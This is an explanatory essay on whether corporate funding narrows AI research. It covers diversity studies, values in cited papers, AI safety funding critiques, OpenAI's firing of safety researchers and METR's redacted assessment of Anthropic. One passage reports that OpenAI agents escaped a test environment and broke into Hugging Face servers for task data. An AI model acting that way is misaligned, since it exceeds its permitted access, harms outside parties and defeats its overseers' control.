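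Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined abstracts from a large public archive of preprints, papers that authors post before or without peer review. Starting from 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020, they picked out those on AI and had an algorithm sort them into more than 550 topics. They then measured diversity in several ways, including the Rao-Stirling index:

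D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of different topics

Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is larger when they rarely appear in the same paper. If a field divides evenly between two unrelated topics (a distance of 1), the index is 0.5, counting the pair in both directions. The index falls to 0.18 if 90% of the work moves to one topic, and to 0.1 if the split stays even but the distance is only 0.2.

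By this index, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Papers with a company author were less diverse than the rest. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers posted after 2015 from each group and got this result on every measure they used. Companies did relatively more work on language, images, recommendations, advertising and computer hardware, while universities did relatively more on medical scans, health care, epidemics, and law and ethics.

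This division of topics is mostly what critics would expect, with some exceptions. Universities did relatively more work on driverless vehicles, an obviously commercial subject. Companies did relatively more on adversarial attacks, which fool an AI system with a specially altered input, although this research exposes weaknesses in products like theirs.

The trend over time is weaker evidence for the criticism than the paper's title suggests. Companies' share of AI research almost doubled over the 2010s, but diversity rose for much of that decade. It later stagnated on most measures and declined on a few.

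MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford had some of the narrowest ranges of research topics, alongside Google and Microsoft, so narrowness is not peculiar to companies. But those four universities are also among the ones that collaborate most with companies. The companies may have influenced them, or may have sought them out because they already specialised in the methods the companies wanted. The margins of error for individual institutions are also wide.

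To check whether companies were narrower than other organisations of similar output, Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations and estimated the difference in 18 ways. Companies came out narrower in 15, but only five of these differences were too large to put down to chance by the usual 5% standard. (The paper's table marks all 18 as at least marginally significant, which the statistics printed beside them don't support.)

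These findings concern where authors worked, not who funded them. About 60% of the papers with a company author also had one from an educational institution, so the comparison doesn't separate companies from universities. Nor does it separate funded professors from unfunded ones. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive and suggest testing for cause by checking whether researchers change topics after they collaborate with a company or move to one. They also acknowledge that some academic diversity may reflect inertia among researchers who lack the skills or hardware for newer methods.

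### Values in influential papers

Authors reveal what their field values when they explain why a project is worth doing. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, published at NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable.

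Of the 100 papers, 96 presented performance as desirable, 89 did so for generalisation (working well on new data) and 84 for efficiency. None mentioned justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight named no social need the work might meet, and only two mentioned possible harm. The share with company ties nearly doubled between the earlier and later papers, to 79%, and the share with ties to big technology firms such as Google and Microsoft rose from 21% to 66%.

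The same figures suggest that the field already had these values before company ties became more common. If half the papers came from each period, at least 46 of the 50 older ones valued performance, because only four papers in the whole set did not. Similarly, at least 48 of the older papers ignored possible harms. Company ties were then little more than half as common as in the later period.

Companies may still have helped to keep those values in place. Testing that would require comparing papers with and without company ties, which Birhane and colleagues leave to future work. Their sample is too small for this, because only about ten of the later papers had no company tie. A simpler explanation for why the papers didn't discuss harms is that nobody had asked researchers to do so. In 2020, the year after the last of these papers, NeurIPS began requiring authors to describe their work's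 potential effects on society.

### A result against the criticism

If companies discouraged attention to social harms, their own scientists should mention such harms less than academics do. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, found hardly any difference and concluded that academics have no ethical "superiority". They searched 10,772 papers published between 2015 and 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR, a computer vision conference, for terms such as "privacy", "accountab" and "ethic". The share of papers containing at least one term differed by only 3.1 percentage points between universities and industry (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.0).

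A word search is a crude test, though. It would count a paper on hiding personal details in training data and a paper calling for a ban on face scanning as equally concerned with society. The search also covered reference lists, so a paper would be counted for citing one article with "fairness" in its title. Company scientists could therefore mention these subjects about as often as academics while writing fewer papers mainly about law and ethics, as Klinger and colleagues found. The list of 34 names that counted as industry is also slightly odd, because it includes the Vector Institute, a nonprofit, and Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, alongside companies such as Google, Microsoft, Toyota and Yandex.

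Hagendorff and Meding also found that industry took up fashionable topics about two years before universities, which they see as evidence that industry sets the trends and drives scientific progress. The words "adversarial" and "reinforcement" were 11.5 percentage points more common in industry papers. But generative adversarial networks, the technique behind much of the interest in "adversarial", came from the University of Montreal in 2014. Companies may have been quicker to adopt good ideas, including academic ones, so their lead doesn't show that they influenced what universities studied.

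In the study, between 15% and 20% of the purely academic papers included thanks to a company in their acknowledgements. Comparing their topics with those of other academic papers would have addressed funding directly, but the published comparisons are between universities and industry.

### Later evidence on AI

Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed wrote in *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) that nobody yet had concrete evidence of how industry's growing presence would affect AI research. They thought academics and companies might divide the work. If so, company involvement could make academic research less like corporate research, because professors who can't compete on large models would look for other problems.

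The newer studies have not settled this. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats a concern from earlier work that companies are pulling research towards a limited number of themes. Gnewuch and colleagues separate papers by funder. From 2018 to 2022, language processing accounted for 31% of the company-funded papers in their sample, computer vision for 27%, and web research and information retrieval for 3%. Going by the number of papers they list for each conference, those subjects made up about 28%, 27% and 5% of all papers. Companies therefore funded these subjects in roughly the same proportions as the field produced papers on them.

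Gnewuch and colleagues also checked which academic fields the papers cited. The ten fields that company-funded papers cited most received 77% of those papers' citations, compared with 75% for papers with public or non-profit funders and 72% for papers with no funder. Company-funded papers cited more linguistics, while papers with other funders cited more theoretical work. Gnewuch and colleagues interpret this as lower thematic diversity, but a gap of two to five percentage points is small. The categories are too broad to show whether funding changes which questions are studied. For example, a paper that improves translation and one that shows a chatbot leaking private messages would both count as language processing.

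The biggest recent change in research topics, the surge of papers on foundation models that Hao and colleagues documented, may have had little to do with grants. Companies clearly influenced what academics study by building most of those models. But a model newly able to write working software would attract researchers regardless of who built it or who funded their work.

### What health research adds

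Health researchers have studied sponsors' effects on research agendas for longer. In 2018 Alice Fabbri and her colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 articles on the subject, found by searching medical and general databases up to September 2017. The industries included tobacco, drugs, food, mining, chemicals and alcohol, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018).

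Sponsors prefer questions about things they can sell. Fabbri gave the example of the medical industry, which she said tends to fund research on potentially lucrative products such as drugs and devices, according to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. Food companies typically pay for research on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, rather than on whole diets. Her team concluded that corporate interests can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health, and recommended more money for independent research and fuller disclosure, according to Corporations and Health's *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*.

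Nineteen of the 36 articles compared research topics by sponsor at one point in time, so they can't show whether funding changed what researchers studied or sponsors chose researchers who were already studying those topics. Ten more relied on surveys and interviews with researchers. The remaining seven used companies' internal documents, which showed industries trying to reshape whole fields to support their legal and political positions.

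The commercial preference very likely extends to computing, since it would be strange if Google paid for research without regard to its business. The findings from internal documents are harder to apply to technology companies, because they show what particular other industries did.

### When public money disappears

The best causal evidence comes from sudden cuts in federal grants. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) uses records of every research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017, including the funders and everyone the grants paid. It identifies 61 narrow federal programmes, such as one for cardiovascular research, whose funding fell by at least 40% in a year and later recovered. It then compares about 1,300 people who had relied on those programmes with 16,700 who had relied on programmes without such a cut.

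This design largely rules out the possibility that the groups differed afterwards because companies had picked certain people, since a cut hit everyone in a narrow field, whatever their talents or interests. The cuts also seem to have had more to do with congressional budgets than with the promise of the research, since funding soon returned to its earlier level and the two groups had been on similar paths before the cuts.

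The affected researchers' total funding fell by 14%, but their private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any private money. They published about 15% fewer papers, and most of the lost papers were basic research, highly cited or in prominent journals. Their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled from about 0.2% a year, but the extra patents tended to be less important. When a private firm owned a patent, that firm had also funded the research in over 40% of cases, compared with 1.6% if the matches had been random.

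So a change in who pays can change what researchers produce, but the study doesn't show how much of the change private money caused. The same researchers lost federal money, gained private money and had less money overall, and any of these could reduce basic research. Babina and colleagues think the private funders' contracts explain the pattern best, because a shortage of money should have reduced patents too. Their private funders include nonprofit organisations as well as companies. They measured how basic the research was, not whether it avoided subjects that might embarrass a sponsor.

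The sample covers university departments generally, including computer science, but the publication results come only from PubMed, a database of biomedical journals, so they include few computing papers. The patent result may also apply poorly to Big Tech's support for professors, because much of that support comes as gifts that give the company no rights to the results.

Computing has had cuts of this size. In 2004 the US government reduced what DARPA, the successor to the Pentagon agency ARPA, spent on university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, a fall of 43%. Babina and colleagues note that one of the government's stated reasons was that companies were paying for more university research. But a 29% rise in business funding for computing from its 2024 level would cover only about 1.4% of total spending, so most researchers who lose a federal grant today would not get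 company money to replace it.

Two health-science studies cited by Babina and colleagues, Myers (2020) and Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021), found that funding and market opportunities have relatively little effect on the direction researchers choose. If the same is true of computing, companies would influence the field mainly by selecting people. But computer scientists may be easier to redirect, because few have to rebuild a laboratory to change topic, and the rush to foundation models shows that they can switch quickly.

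### A study that would settle it

A company could help answer the question by releasing its records of who applied for its research awards. Suppose that reviewers score every proposal out of 100 and the company funds those with 80 or more. Applicants who scored 79 and 81 are probably much alike, apart from the money. If the winners' later papers cover different topics from those of the near misses, the award is the likely reason. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. Researchers using it would need to define the topics in advance and have people who don't know who won classify the papers.

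The number of applicants is the main practical difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% standard, each side of the threshold needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of losers and winners who go on to study a given topic. Detecting a shift from 40% to 60%, as in the earlier example, takes about 95 on each side. A shift from 40% to 50% takes about 385. If a programme has 20 applicants a year close enough to the line on each side, the larger effect would need five years of records and the smaller one nineteen, so several companies would have to pool theirs. Choosing at random among proposals of similar quality, as the British Academy does for some small grants, would make the comparison cleaner still.

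Even a perfect comparison of winning and losing applicants would measure only how researchers change direction after the award. Both groups have written proposals to please the company, so any change they made in order to apply would cancel out. To detect that change, one could compare applicants with similar colleagues who didn't apply, starting several years before the company announced the award. To detect selection, one would have to test whether the company scores proposals on some topics lower than equally good proposals on others. Independent reviewers would have to judge the quality without knowing the company's decision.

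Unfunded researchers are an imperfect comparison group too. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that studies of direct ties to companies can miss corporate influence on academics who have none. If a company's interests shape which questions a whole field studies, funded and unfunded researchers will work on similar questions, and even a careful study could find no effect of funding. A neighbouring field with little company money might then be a better comparison.

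Researchers can do some of this work without a company's permission. They could answer much of the question with the database that Babina and colleagues used if its managers matched the researchers in it to computing conference papers as well as biomedical ones. They can already test the effect of data access, because X ended affordable access for researchers and Meta closed CrowdTangle without withdrawing anyone's grant. If academics who had depended on those sources then changed topics, while colleagues with similar funding but different data did not, the loss of data access, not funding, would explain the change.

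## Does the criticism apply to AI safety research?

AI safety research is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including by acting against the wishes of the people who run them. Much of it concerns *alignment*, which means getting a model to behave as its developers or users intend. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do a lot of this research themselves and also pay outsiders to do it. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, nonprofits and others working on how to control AI systems more capable than people.

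Private donors pay for much of the rest, and some of them made money from the industry. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many smaller safety groups, invested early in both DeepMind and Anthropic. These investments create a conflict of interest, but donors who hold them don't necessarily favor the industry. Tallinn, for example, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to slow the industry down.

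### The charge

Critics say that safety researchers treat danger as a property of the model that engineers can remove, when much of the harm comes from how companies sell AI and how customers use it. They also say that safety research takes money from work on harms already happening, such as discrimination and surveillance.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members refuse funding from Big Tech, makes the complaint about money in *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (October 2026). It argues that funders close to Silicon Valley increasingly dominate the field and care more about "far-flung existential harms" than about the power of AI companies. It says money is "flooding towards still-mythical AI sentience" while research on manipulation, criminal profiling, biased decisions, disinformation and job losses is underfunded.

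In a Coalition survey of its members, 72% of the AI researchers who answered called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier to their work, and 55% of respondents said their personal safety was getting worse. The Coalition's announcement doesn't give the number of respondents. The margin of error on the 72% would be about 12 percentage points with 50 respondents and about four with 500. Whatever the number, people who join a coalition for independent research are probably more worried about obstacles to it than other researchers are.

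Neither percentage measures where the money went. The Coalition also attributes the shortage to US government grant cuts and to foundations' fear that the Trump administration will target them if they fund work on disinformation or discrimination. Those pressures would exist even if nobody studied AI safety. The Coalition was already warning of a "collapse of support for public-interest research" a year earlier, according to *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research* (2025).

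A field's share of funding can also fall without the amount falling. Suppose foundations give $100 million a year to research on present harms and $50 million to safety, and a new donor adds $100 million for safety. The share going to present harms drops from 67% to 40%, but the amount is still $100 million. The complaint would be right if the donor would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination, or if existing funders had switched to safety. The Coalition may know of such cases, but its announcement gives no amounts. Its members have avoided one conflict of interest by refusing Big Tech's money, but they compete with safety researchers for grants, so they have a stake in this argument too.

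### What companies study

There is better evidence about which topics companies research. Chesterman and Loy write that companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and on testing before release, while problems in products already in use, such as bias, are "less likely to be supported". They cite *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), in which Strauss, Moure and colleagues counted papers and citations, not financial support, and claimed that companies' attention to such problems had waned.

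Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. An OpenAI model helped pick these out and put each one into a single category on the basis of its title and abstract. (The paper names three different OpenAI models in different places.)

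The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and testing, especially the most cited ones. Research on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. But safety made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were also each cited far more for safety work than any of the six universities.

Strauss and colleagues then searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones. The table shows their counts and each count as a share of the group's total. A paper with half its authors at OpenAI counts as half an OpenAI paper.

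| Subject of the search | Academic papers | Share of 3,578 | Company papers | Share of 1,527 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam, phishing | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Medical settings | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
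| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Any of these | 217 | 6.1% | 67 | 4.4% |

Relative to their output, universities published nearly three times as much as companies on misinformation, while companies published twice as much on accuracy, perhaps because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up. The two groups hardly differed on persuasion and flattery. These subjects were rare everywhere, which company incentives can't fully explain. Another cause, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that companies don't share their records of how people use their models, so academics have little to study.

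The search was also crude. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research, so many of the others may have been about using AI in banks and hospitals. The search had no terms for discrimination or surveillance, although Strauss and colleagues' separate category for ethics and bias covers discrimination. The study compares companies with universities, so it doesn't show how company funding affects the academics who accept it.

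Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy in which "the model itself is the source of risk". They trace that philosophy to writers on existential risk and say it spread through the companies and then to university centres at Berkeley and Stanford. If they are right, companies didn't invent the framing, though they may have hired and promoted people who already held it.

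AI companies' research priorities don't match those of people worried about catastrophe. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) categorized 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It identified three neglected areas that the companies had little incentive to take up: building deliberately deceptive models to test safety methods on, studying how AI systems interact, and designing systems to be safe from the start. People who fear losing control of AI would want more research in all three.

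Some harms come from the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information they needed for a task. Better training might prevent that. But an employer could use a perfectly obedient model to watch its staff all day, and alignment would then be only a technical fix, because the harm comes from how the employer uses the model. The criticism of technical framing therefore applies to some harms but not others, and researchers have to say which kind their project addresses.

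### The reply from safety researchers

Many people who work on AI safety want governments to restrict the companies. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models in 2023, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in a public letter that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In 2025, former OpenAI employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to become a for-profit business, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reported. Several of the signers had been researchers at OpenAI,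 according to Fortune.

Tobacco companies paid for research that would leave the public unsure whether cigarettes were dangerous. AI safety researchers do the opposite when they tell the public that AI may be far more dangerous than it looks, and some of them want the companies to stop developing it.

Some AI safety work also addresses present harms. The 2024 letter listed existing inequalities first among its risks, then manipulation and misinformation, and later human extinction, according to VentureBeat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on both current harms and existential safety.

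The reply works well against the comparison with manufactured doubt, but less well against the charge of industrial distraction, which doesn't depend on creating doubt. Safety research is an unusual distraction because it keeps attention on the companies' own product, unlike Coca-Cola's studies of exercise. A critic can still object that it moves attention from current products to future ones. For example, a halt to training larger models would do nothing about the face recognition and hiring programs already in use.

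The kind of law people ask for also matters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A company could fit an off switch and keep selling its systems, and by Ochigame's account, companies can accept laws that require adjustments of this kind. Researchers who call for a halt therefore have a much better answer to the criticism than those who call for standards.

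Donors can also produce a funding effect, one that favors alarming findings. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, September 2026) announced a survey in which most national security experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, and the result suits its campaign. The result may still be right, but it deserves the same caution as a company's study finding that its own product is safe.

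Company researchers also publish results that are unflattering to their employers. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed the model's behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is awkward for a company to publish about a product it sells to businesses, and it is hard to imagine a cigarette maker doing the same. It also strengthens the case for the team's own work, since people have more reason to look inside a model if they can't rely on its training.

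Even when a company publishes candid research, outsiders can't tell what it has held back. Google's publication review shows that a company can ask for changes to a paper before anyone outside sees it. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a "chilling effect" on people at the company who tried to publish about the risks of advanced AI. He also said that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to release. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

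### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later, in an open letter to the company's safety bodies, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

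OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not identify the information or policies involved, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

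Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

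Both accounts could be largely true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule because he thinks safety requires it, and a company can enforce a real rule more readily against people who cause it trouble. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material. Until then, the case is not evidence that OpenAI punishes people for warning about its products.

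The dismissals at OpenAI show how little protection a safety researcher inside a company has. OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty. A university can discipline a professor too, but usually not for talking to a critic of the company that funds the laboratory. The dismissals also suggest that company safety staff are not there only to make their employer look responsible, since people doing only that would be unlikely to get into such a dispute.

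The three wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three no longer worked there, so their account is second-hand, and they had an obvious grievance. If they are right, the fear would also harm outside evaluators such as METR, which relies on company staff to explain what its evaluators are looking at and would learn less from staff who were worried about their jobs.

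### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR needed mainly to analyse data.

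METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

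Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators report that they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

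Readers of METR's assessment were much better informed than readers of the Meta election studies, who didn't learn of 63 temporary changes to the platforms until later. METR's readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, but they still can't check the conclusion. METR says that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts might have chosen a different one. Anthropic's reason for removing it is plausible, since a rival could use details of how it does research. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and only people who have seen the material can judge.

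METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report did allow it to make criticisms that nobody could have made from the public version alone. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

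Anthropic had not denied METR access over earlier criticism either. In May 2026 METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Three months later Anthropic gave METR's people access for the longer study. This example involves only one evaluator and one company, and Anthropic could refuse next time. METR also works more closely with Anthropic than the word "independent" suggests. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, it commented on drafts, and both the report and the review were revised several times as a result.

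This kind of work can be done without heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

The finding was useful to people who want to restrain Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took it as a sign that time was running out and wrote that "we could stop the labs". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called on the industry to slow down. But news that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before does not necessarily hurt its business.

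METR assessed the speed of progress, so its work can't show whether Anthropic would give the same access to someone studying discrimination. The Coalition's members say that AI developers shut them out. Companies may give access more readily to people who study catastrophic risk than to people who study whom their products harm now. That would be industrial selection by access instead of money. Testing this would require a list of the access requests each company has received from both groups and how it answered them.

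## Whether universities should take the money, and on what terms

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and gave few details of the fund, according to *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026). The sum is large for the subject. All businesses together paid for $188 million of computing research at US universities in 2024, but Anthropic's money may have to last several years.

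Anthropic set out its plans that July in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, and none will be below $1 million, so the fund can pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects of the usual size. Only institutions can apply. Under an earlier programme, Anthropic offered economists $10,000 to $50,000 each, but it found many small grants hard to manage.

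The fund's five priorities are AI in the workplace, retraining, income support, giving workers a stake in AI's profits, and public investment. Some of this research could cost Anthropic money, since it includes comparing taxes on profits, compute and automation. But all five are about adapting to AI. None covers whether governments should slow its adoption or how much market power AI companies have, though Anthropic says it welcomes ambitious proposals on other subjects.

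A university also needs to know who selects the projects, who owns the data and who may publish. Anthropic doesn't answer these questions in its agenda or on the fund's web page, *Economic Futures*. It says it wants partners who will publicly share what they learn at key milestones, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that they can publish without its approval. The grant agreements may specify these terms. By comparison, Equitable Growth, a nonprofit that funds research on AI and workers, named its five advisers, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman, in *Promoting competition and supporting workers in an era of AI innovation* (2024).

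OpenAI (2026) has published fuller terms for a rival programme. The programme offers $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant, and, under a non-disclosure agreement, access to data on how people use OpenAI's products. Researchers control the design and analysis, but they must share interim findings and put publications through an agreed OpenAI review, which covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Checking for private data is reasonable, but a company could use "appropriate context" to bargain over how an economist presents an unwelcome result. OpenAI calls the terms preliminary, so a university could try to narrow them.

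### The case for accepting

The best reason to take the money is that social scientists have few alternatives. By August 2026 the National Science Foundation had made no new awards that year in economics, sociology or political science through its social sciences directorate. Universities sometimes pay only 5% to 10% of researchers' salaries and rely on grants for the rest (Fortune, 2025). A forum of research universities in May 2026 discussed how federal funding had become less predictable, but concluded that philanthropy does most good when it complements public money (URA, 2026).

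People who make this case also point to a longer decline in US federal spending on research and development, which fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.63% in 2022, according to Elephant in the Lab. That comparison is a poor measure of university funding because it starts during the space race and includes weapons development. The cuts of 2026 are stronger evidence for their case.

Some of the research is also urgent and expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped pay for a trial that gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. The payments alone cost $36 million. Altman had publicly favoured a basic income, but the researchers reported in 2024 that recipients worked a little over an hour less per week. The trial shows that a technology executive's money can pay for a useful study with an awkward result, although one trial can't show that sponsors have no influence.

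Companies also have data that nobody else holds. For example, only Anthropic knows what people ask Claude to do. It has promised to publish more detailed figures on this, more often, through its Economic Index. Public data has an advantage over a grant because the company's critics can use it too. The need for data is therefore a better reason to ask companies to release it than to take their money.

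### The case for refusing

Farrell, Gopnik and Evans argue in *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart* that social science, which grew out of attempts to understand the Industrial Revolution, should now do the same for AI. They worry that federal cuts and company money are instead moving social scientists into research that favours AI's creators. Farrell (2026), in *How should social science think about AI?*, quotes their complaint that the companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Anthropic's priorities fit that description fairly well. Farrell also suspects that the companies want to make an unpopular technology easier to accept. He has no direct evidence of this, but the complaint about priorities doesn't depend on that suspicion being right.

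In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (September 2026), Cailin O'Connor asked what the "funding-starved social sciences" would lose by accepting the money. The idea of industrial distraction, which she developed earlier with Freeborn, suggests one possible loss. If Anthropic funded excellent trials of retraining and income support, economists could learn a great deal about how to help people who lose their jobs but much less about whether employers should replace them.

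When researchers refuse the money individually, they may skew the field further. Suppose 50 economists study how to cushion job losses and 50 study whether to slow AI down, and each publishes one paper a year. Anthropic then awards 20 grants, each of which doubles the recipient's output. If the recipients come equally from both groups, each group publishes 60 papers. If everyone who studies whether to slow AI down refuses to apply, the split is 70 to 50. Those who refused have kept their independence, but the effect on the field is the same as if the company had funded only the other group. Refusal is more likely to protect the field if most researchers join in or if another funder supports those who refuse.

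### Disclosure and audits

When researchers disclose who paid for a result, readers can discount it accordingly. But journals mostly take authors' word for their industry ties, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors often omit recent ones. Journals could audit a random sample of accepted papers by comparing the authors' declarations with their CVs and grant records, and publish corrections.

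Audits work only if the auditor has good records. Suppose a journal checks 10% of papers, and an author publishes five without declaring a tie. If auditors find the tie in every paper they check, the author has a 41% chance of getting caught. But public records revealed only 14% of the company-funded years on the CVs of the editors in that study. If auditors found ties at that rate, the chance would be about 7%.

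US law partly solves the problem of undisclosed payments in medicine by requiring drug and device makers to report their payments to doctors in a public database. Researchers have used it to find payments that authors left out of their disclosures. Technology companies don't have to report their payments to academics. A similar database would help auditors more than another disclosure form for authors.

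The evidence on how readers use disclosures is mixed. In a 2012 experiment by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, doctors trusted a drug trial less when told that a company had paid for it, whether or not the trial was rigorous. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice, and the guessers didn't discount it enough. Even perfect disclosure wouldn't address the questions that nobody received money to study.

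### Keeping researchers and companies apart

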